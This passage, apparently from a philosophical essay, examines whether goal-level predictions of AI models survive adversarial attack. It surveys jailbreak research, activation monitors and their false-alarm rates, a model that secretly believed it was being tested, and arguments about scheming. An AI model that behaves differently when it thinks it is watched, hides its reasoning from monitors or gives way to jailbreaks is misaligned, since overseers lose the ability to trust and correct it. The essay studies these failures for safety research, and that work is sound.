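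Another of Bennett's examples suggests a test for what an assistant wants. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or only to climb a tree. To tell which, we need cases in which the right response to a leopard is something other than climbing. Similarly, to tell whether an assistant aims to avoid harm or only tends to refuse, we need cases in which it avoids harm without refusing. In one such case, Gemma 3 gave the supposed weapon-builder a letter as instructed, but chose a wrong one that would disrupt the plan. The training method that OpenAI adopted with GPT-5 should lead to more such cases, because it rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. The more ways an assistant has of avoiding harm, the more useful the goal is for grouping them. By this standard, attributing the goal was barely justified for some chat models of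 2023, and it is probably easier to justify for newer ones.

### Predictions made before the event

Many of the lower-level accounts came after the failures they explain. Researchers already had a working string when they discovered that it suppressed the refusal direction, and they traced the disguised-bomb jailbreak after it had succeeded. An explanation produced after the fact could be as ad hoc as Jones's story about chocolates wrapped in foil.

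The better accounts have also led to correct predictions, such as that removing the punctuation would strengthen the disguised-bomb jailbreak and that deeper refusal training would weaken several attacks. But these predictions concern experiments by people with access to the model. None would let an ordinary user tell whether an unfamiliar prompt will work by reading it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, treats predicting behaviour in novel situations as an open problem.

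Dennett ranks a correct physical prediction above all others, but lower-level accounts can be wrong, including theories about what some part of a network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate, about 50 of every 1,000 meaningless signals will look meaningful. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against a definite alternative. Reblitz-Richardson's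 comparison with a random direction was such a test, and it eliminated an apparent effect of the harm signal in Llama.

Even when researchers find a real signal inside a model, it can be hard to tell what the signal represents. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect, for instance, whether the model represents a sentence as true. One probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general signal for truth. A probe might also detect "widely believed by experts" instead of "true", since the two would match on most test sentences. And probes can hardly distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a cautious person treats a gun as loaded. In people, we tell these apart by changing the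 stakes and observing whether they still act on the claim. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour across many settings and use internal evidence alongside it.

Their objection also applies to the harm signal, which might represent something closer to "developers would want this refused". Researchers name a direction after the behaviour they used to find it, so even at the design stance we still have to interpret what the system does.

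Researchers still disagree about what the parts inside networks do, as a dispute from October 2026 shows. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition in an image classifier. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron had looked like an arbitrary mixture, but Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed shapes. This revised design-level description also fits cases beyond the original two, since the neuron fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

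If Cammarata is right about large networks in general, superposition may explain fewer real adversarial examples than the results from toy networks suggest. The toy results would still be valid for those networks, because they had to fit 100 features into 20 units.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is a neuron's positive or negative range. For the much older GPT-2 XL, his figure is about 70% of neurons, from a sample of 500, compared with the 1.7% he managed to interpret in 2023. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

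Knowing what each neuron does is not the same as predicting what the model will do. According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters recalls that pioneers of interpretability hoped to anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. Explaining individual neurons falls short of that goal.

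### Knowing when to drop

Two leading interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. Google DeepMind researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey lists three uses for this research: finding the causes of bad behaviour after an incident, catching such behaviour as it happens, and anticipating how training will affect a model.

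Partial tools already help with the first two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description preserved much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

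The auditors learned one of the model's beliefs from its activations. Someone who had seen the model behave well in tests could now correct the belief they attributed to it, then predict its behavior in ordinary use by reasoning from its goals as before. Evidence from inside a model can therefore be used to correct a goal-level prediction as well as to replace it.

This supports the reply that we should mix stances case by case. We would predict from goals by default and drop to the design or physical stance only where that fails, as an opponent might play normally against the chess program except in the type of position where it gives away its queen. The forced-drop argument's conclusion is compatible with this reply because it concerns only the cases where predicting from goals fails.

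Those cases are hard to recognise in time. The chess opponent can see the dangerous position on the board, but an altered photograph looks ordinary. A predictor who mixes stances therefore needs a warning from a lower level, such as a monitor that reads activations while the model runs. Anthropic already runs monitors that were developed from tools for translating activations into text, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for such warnings is growing because people currently rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

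Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are successful jailbreaks, and that a monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of all other requests. It will flag 90 jailbreaks and 999 other requests, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, perhaps with a slower and more resource-intensive method, but not to assume that the assistant has been fooled. The monitor will also miss ten jailbreaks, and anyone predicting from the assistant's goals will still expect the assistant to refuse those requests.

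## How far goal-level descriptions of networks reach

We can reasonably predict from goals by default, and drop to a lower stance where that fails, only if goal-level predictions are usually right. Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where they failed, so we should also look at how accurate they are when nobody is attacking the network.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, tests whether an observer can predict a model's answers by attributing a single degree of belief to it. The questions come from three domains:

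- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease,
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf,
- whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the other.

In each domain, Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases and gave nine models 16 different prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the answer was to be yes, in slightly different formats. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these also specified how sure the model should be before acting, and did so in three ways. A prompt could state a threshold of 10%, offer a bet that gains nine points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, or say that missing an ill patient is nine times as costly as screening a healthy one. These are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected result, because a bet that gains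 *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above

1 / (*r* + 1).

If a model assigns a patient a 15% chance of being ill, that number determines what all 12 of its answers should be. It should screen the patient if the threshold is 5% or 10%, but not if it is 20% or 33.3%. It should accept the bets that gain 19 or 9 points and decline those that gain 4 or 2, and its answers to the four prompts about costs should split in the same way.

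Real answers are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder assumed only that a model becomes more likely to say yes as its degree of belief *z* rises:

log-odds of "yes" = *α* + *β* × log-odds of *z*, with *β* greater than zero.

Here *α* and *β* determine the degree of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and how sharply it switches. The researchers estimated both for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

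For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Results were much weaker for less capable models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, made no detectable difference, so the success doesn't depend on an attribution flexible enough to fit almost anything.

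In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder applied the method to prompts and subjects it had not been fitted to. They estimated the curves from two of the three ways of stating the decision and predicted answers to the remaining one. They also fitted the curves in two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the wording and the domain were new. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models. Some of these also treated equivalent decisions differently, often requiring a higher probability before accepting a bet. A list of a system's known responses could not have predicted answers to a kind of prompt missing from the list.

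With the best models, simply asking the model for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full method. But the belief may be a property of one conversation more than of the model as a whole. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had followed.

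These experiments test a model's beliefs when the instructions supply its goal. Because the prompt specifies how much each mistake matters, the results reveal little about what goals the model would have otherwise. Each decision is also independent of the others, and nobody altered the patient records or game transcripts to mislead the model. The results therefore support goal-level prediction for capable models on non-adversarial inputs, but they don't show whether an assistant has a standing goal of avoiding harm or how it would respond to an attack.

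### Agents, devices and mice

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compared two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device follows a table that lists a response to each immediate situation, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

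*A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability from the device hypotheses.

They tested the formula on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds were more than a hundred million to one in favour of the device hypotheses. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of the agent hypotheses. The odds also favoured the agent hypotheses when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because even an inefficient route to a distant balloon is hard to explain by reactions to walls.

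In another test, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned to a different one. The evidence was overwhelmingly for the agent hypotheses if they allowed for occasional changes of goal, and overwhelmingly against them if they assumed one fixed goal. So the same behaviour can count for or against the intentional stance, depending on which attributions the observer considers.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that this approach has trouble in simple settings with only a few possible behaviours. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. An image classifier, once trained, seems to fail this test, because it will label a photograph "dog" whether the label helps someone find a pet or sets off an alarm. An assistant can pass at least sometimes, since it may answer differently when a user explains the consequences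 of its answer.

Instead of a verdict, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score for how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. They imagine agents that pursue the goal with every level of competence, from choosing at random to always choosing best, and use whichever level fits the system most closely. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

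average of [log *P*(action taken) − log(1/*n*)],

where *P* is the probability that the best-fitting imaginary agent gives to the action. The second term is what random guessing would achieve, so the score measures how much the goal adds. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

Take a mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, and the score in natural logarithms is

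0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. The first mouse therefore scores 28% of the maximum, which is also the share of bits that Dennett's "bar code" description would save at 20% noise. Both calculations measure how much a simple pattern with exceptions helps a predictor.

We can apply this score to the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from the robustness leaderboard, with the goal of giving the correct label. There are ten labels, so the maximum is log 10, or about 2.30. The classifier is right on 94.78% of ordinary test pictures and scores about 1.98. Under attack it is never right, and its score falls to about 0.11. The remaining 0.11 reflects the opposite goal, because the score is also positive when a system reliably misses a target. For the same reason, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese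 would also score 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that their goal-directedness score applies only to the inputs it is measured on, and that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if they end up in different situations. The score also depends on what the proposed goal is about. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get a perfect score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces.

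Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the two goals may predict the same play. In the same way, "avoid harm" and "avoid harm in plainly worded requests" predict the same refusals until someone sends an oddly worded request. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that we can usually interpret a system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

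Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections applies to attacks. Calculating the mouse's score requires assuming that nothing in the maze reacts to the mouse. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. An attacker resembles the second mouse, because they choose each input based on how the network responds. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is still useful to someone predicting the system's behavior, as long as the model's assumptions about where inputs come from are true.

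### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A system that often misses its apparent goal may be pursuing a different one, or it may not be pursuing anything consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these possibilities by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

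Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If a model gets a question wrong a fraction *p* of the time, the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0%, and a model that is wrong one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%.

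Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of this was because harder questions require more reasoning. But even on the same question, a model's errors were more scattered when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy hardly changed.

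Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

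Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the result will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that their tasks had clear correct answers, which is an important limitation. A more capable system trained to do the wrong thing may do it more consistently.

Adversarial examples show that an error can be perfectly consistent without serving any goal. An ordinary classifier gives an altered photograph of a cat the same label every time. If that label is "toaster", all of the error is bias, but nobody would infer that the classifier wants to find toasters. By contrast, if an assistant gives in to a harmful request once in 200 identical tries, the error-incoherence is 99.5%, even though it refuses almost every time. Repeating one input shows whether an error is stable, but to tell whether it serves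 a goal, we need to know whether behaviour is consistent across different inputs, as Smolin and Wilder's decisions were.

### What it costs to break a refusal

Nobody can list every prompt that an assistant will fail to refuse, so testers measure how hard it is to find one. They look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests.

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published tests of four leading models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model, all based on publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

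| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but this doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail. Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for such jailbreaks automatically. As with robust accuracy, a good result can mean either that the model is secure or that the search was too weak.

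Figures from the UK AI Security Institute show that jailbreaking now takes more effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. But the UK government acknowledged that every system tested was still vulnerable in some way. According to The Decoder, the institute's researchers took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

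Progress against jailbreaks is not steady either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions regressions in jailbreak resistance that led the company to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the gains in security to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, found that attributed beliefs predict behaviour better in more capable models. The two studies used different models and measures, so we can't compare them exactly. Still, we shouldn't infer from a model's coherence in ordinary decisions that it will be hard to attack.

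### Four readings of the failures

There are at least four ways to describe a network that behaves as if it had a goal until somebody attacks it. All of them are consistent with the failure, so we have to compare what else they would lead us to expect.

| Reading | What else we should find |
|---|---|
| The network has no stable goal | Its behaviour also fails to fit together when nobody is attacking |
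| It has a goal within a bounded range of inputs | Failures begin where training stopped, and further training moves that edge |
| Its goal is intact, but something corrupted its perception or control | It continues to serve the goal in whatever ways the corruption leaves open |
| The goal belongs to a persona that the attack displaced | Many traits change together and stay changed for a while |

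Goal-level prediction succeeds on ordinary inputs, which would be hard to explain if networks had no stable goals. For example, assistants refuse harmful requests that have few words in common, and capable models apply the same belief consistently to decisions that are worded differently. The view that networks lack stable goals is more plausible for weak models, for long tasks in which errors follow no consistent pattern, and for harmful requests that succeed only once in many identical tries. It doesn't explain why one attack would work on three quarters of the requests in a whole subject area.

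The bounded-goal reading fits the effects of training well. Adversarial training raises a classifier's robust accuracy from zero to over 70%, and training an assistant to recover from a harmful opening makes several attacks less effective. The reading also explains why unfamiliar formats get past refusal. But the range of inputs it covers has no clear boundary. An altered photograph is usually much closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than two ordinary photographs of cats are to each other, so the range can't include everything that resembles the training pictures. We could define it by how the inputs arise, for example as photographs that nobody has tampered with, but a user who has only the photograph can't tell whether it was tampered with. If we define the range as all the inputs on which the prediction succeeds, the reading can never be wrong and predicts nothing.

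Evidence that a model still registers harm supports the corruption reading but doesn't establish it. Zhao and colleagues found such evidence in most successful jailbreaks that used meaningless strings. If the goal of avoiding harm had also survived, the assistant should pursue it by other means. It might add a warning, leave out a crucial step or refuse the next request, as a person who signs a contract under threat may try to alert someone afterwards. The model that spelled out the disguised word "bomb" did stop after one sentence. But many jailbroken assistants give competent answers, which suggests that they retain something closer to a recognition of harm than to a goal of preventing it.

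Someone could test this by adapting Smolin and Wilder's method: keep the attack in the prompt, use several questions to infer how harmful the model takes the request to be, and then offer it ways of avoiding harm other than refusing. If the model used them, only its refusal had failed. The test would not work for an image classifier, which can only give a label and so has no other way to show that its goal was intact when the label is wrong.

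The persona reading makes the boldest prediction, because a model that takes on a new character should also change its manners, values and answers to unrelated questions. This happens in role-play jailbreaks, where the model's first answer in character helps predict whether it will answer a harmful question next. The reading also implies that reminding the model who it is should restore the refusal. If a meaningless string removes refusals but changes nothing else about the assistant, the string hasn't replaced the persona. The reading doesn't apply to classifiers, because they have no personas.

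Orseau and colleagues' calculation also gives a way to judge when a change of persona is a fair explanation. Each change of goal divides the probability of the agent hypothesis by roughly the number of steps so far times the number of possible goals, which is about 400 after 100 steps with four possible goals. Suppose the new goal gives each later action a probability of 95% and the old goal gives it 5%. Each action then favours the new goal by 19 to 1, so the evidence outweighs the factor of 400 after three actions, but not if the system returns to its old behaviour after one.

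Each of these readings suits some cases better than others. Role-play jailbreaks best fit the displaced persona, and odd formats fit the bounded goal. When a model occasionally lapses across identical attempts, some randomness in how its reply begins is enough to explain the lapse. Jailbreaks that use meaningless strings resemble corrupted control, although we don't know how much of a goal remains in those cases.

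### From observed inputs to unobserved ones

Many arguments about the dangers of AI rely on the goal-level prediction that an advanced system with the wrong goal will one day do something new and disastrous because it serves that goal. Some AI safety researchers who accept Dennett's account of agency object that it can't support this prediction. If having a goal only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behavior, our evidence comes from the situations we have observed, none of which involved human extinction. Successful predictions in those situations don't explain why the system should remain predictable in the same way in new ones.

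This objection applies to reassuring predictions as much as alarming ones. Suppose we are deciding between two descriptions of an assistant, that it avoids harm and that it refuses requests resembling its safety training. Both predict equally well that it will refuse any plainly worded harmful request, so even ten thousand such refusals would give us no reason to favor one description over the other.

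An input on which the descriptions disagree is far more informative. If the first description gives a 95% probability of refusal for a request in an unfamiliar format and the second gives 20%, one refusal favours the first by almost 5 to 1, and one answer favours the second by 16 to 1. A single well-chosen test can therefore provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary observations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach by changing an agent's environment in controlled ways and examining its internal states as well as its actions.

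One reply to the objection is that an attribution should count as good only if it also predicts behaviour in new kinds of situation. Smolin and Wilder's method met that standard to a limited extent when it transferred from two domains to a third. But someone who adopts this standard still needs a reason to expect success before the new situation arises. Defenders of the intentional stance generally agree, and say the reason must come from assumptions about how the system works and how it learned. They think these assumptions supplement the intentional stance, which still explains what we mean by calling something an agent. Critics think an argument about risk depends entirely on the assumptions. This disagreement matters little for prediction, since both sides accept that past success is not enough.

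Every prediction goes beyond what people have observed, including those of physics. But the laws of physics have held up in tests under an enormous variety of conditions, whereas goal-level predictions about networks can fail on inputs very close to ordinary ones. The success of these predictions on observed inputs therefore doesn't justify relying on them for all inputs. Some extrapolations are still less doubtful than others, since refusals are more dependable on requests similar to those in the safety training.

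### Whether a goal lies behind the pattern

Goal realism holds that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that causes its behaviour. If this were true, extrapolating to situations nobody has observed would be easier to justify, because the same goal could operate in every situation. Goal reductionism holds that talk of goals summarises many lower-level dispositions, and that there is no further inner goal behind them.

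Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) defended reductionism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to an argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. The argument is roughly that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few goals would make it behave well sincerely. Since both kinds of AI would look the same in training, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

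Belrose and Pope replied that a similar argument would imply that trained networks fail on new examples, since there are vastly more ways for a network to fit only its training examples than to fit both. Trained networks often do well on new examples, so counting possibilities doesn't tell us what training will produce. They also objected that the original argument treats a goal as filling a slot inside the AI, separate from everything the AI has learned to do. If goals are summaries of behaviour and its causes, there is no separate slot for training to fill.

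A realist can accept the point about counting and still maintain that some networks develop inner goals. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. The realist's case would be stronger if we found a component that represents an outcome, and changing it made the system pursue a different outcome by whatever means suit the situation. The refusal direction falls well short of this, because changing it mainly switches one kind of response on or off. The assistant axis affects a wider range of behaviour, but what it changes looks more like character than a single aim. For the models examined this way, the evidence fits reductionism better. Reductionism may not hold for systems trained to pursue long projects, where a lasting representation of the intended outcome would be useful.

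Under reductionism, goals can still be real in Dennett's sense, since a summary that shortens the description of behaviour captures a real pattern. Scheming also remains possible, because learned dispositions could include deceiving people in some circumstances. In practice, before extrapolating to a new situation, a realist has to find the inner goal and show that it still controls behaviour there, while a reductionist has to show that the dispositions behind the old behaviour will still work together. Jailbreaks show that the disposition to refuse can fail while the ability to answer remains.
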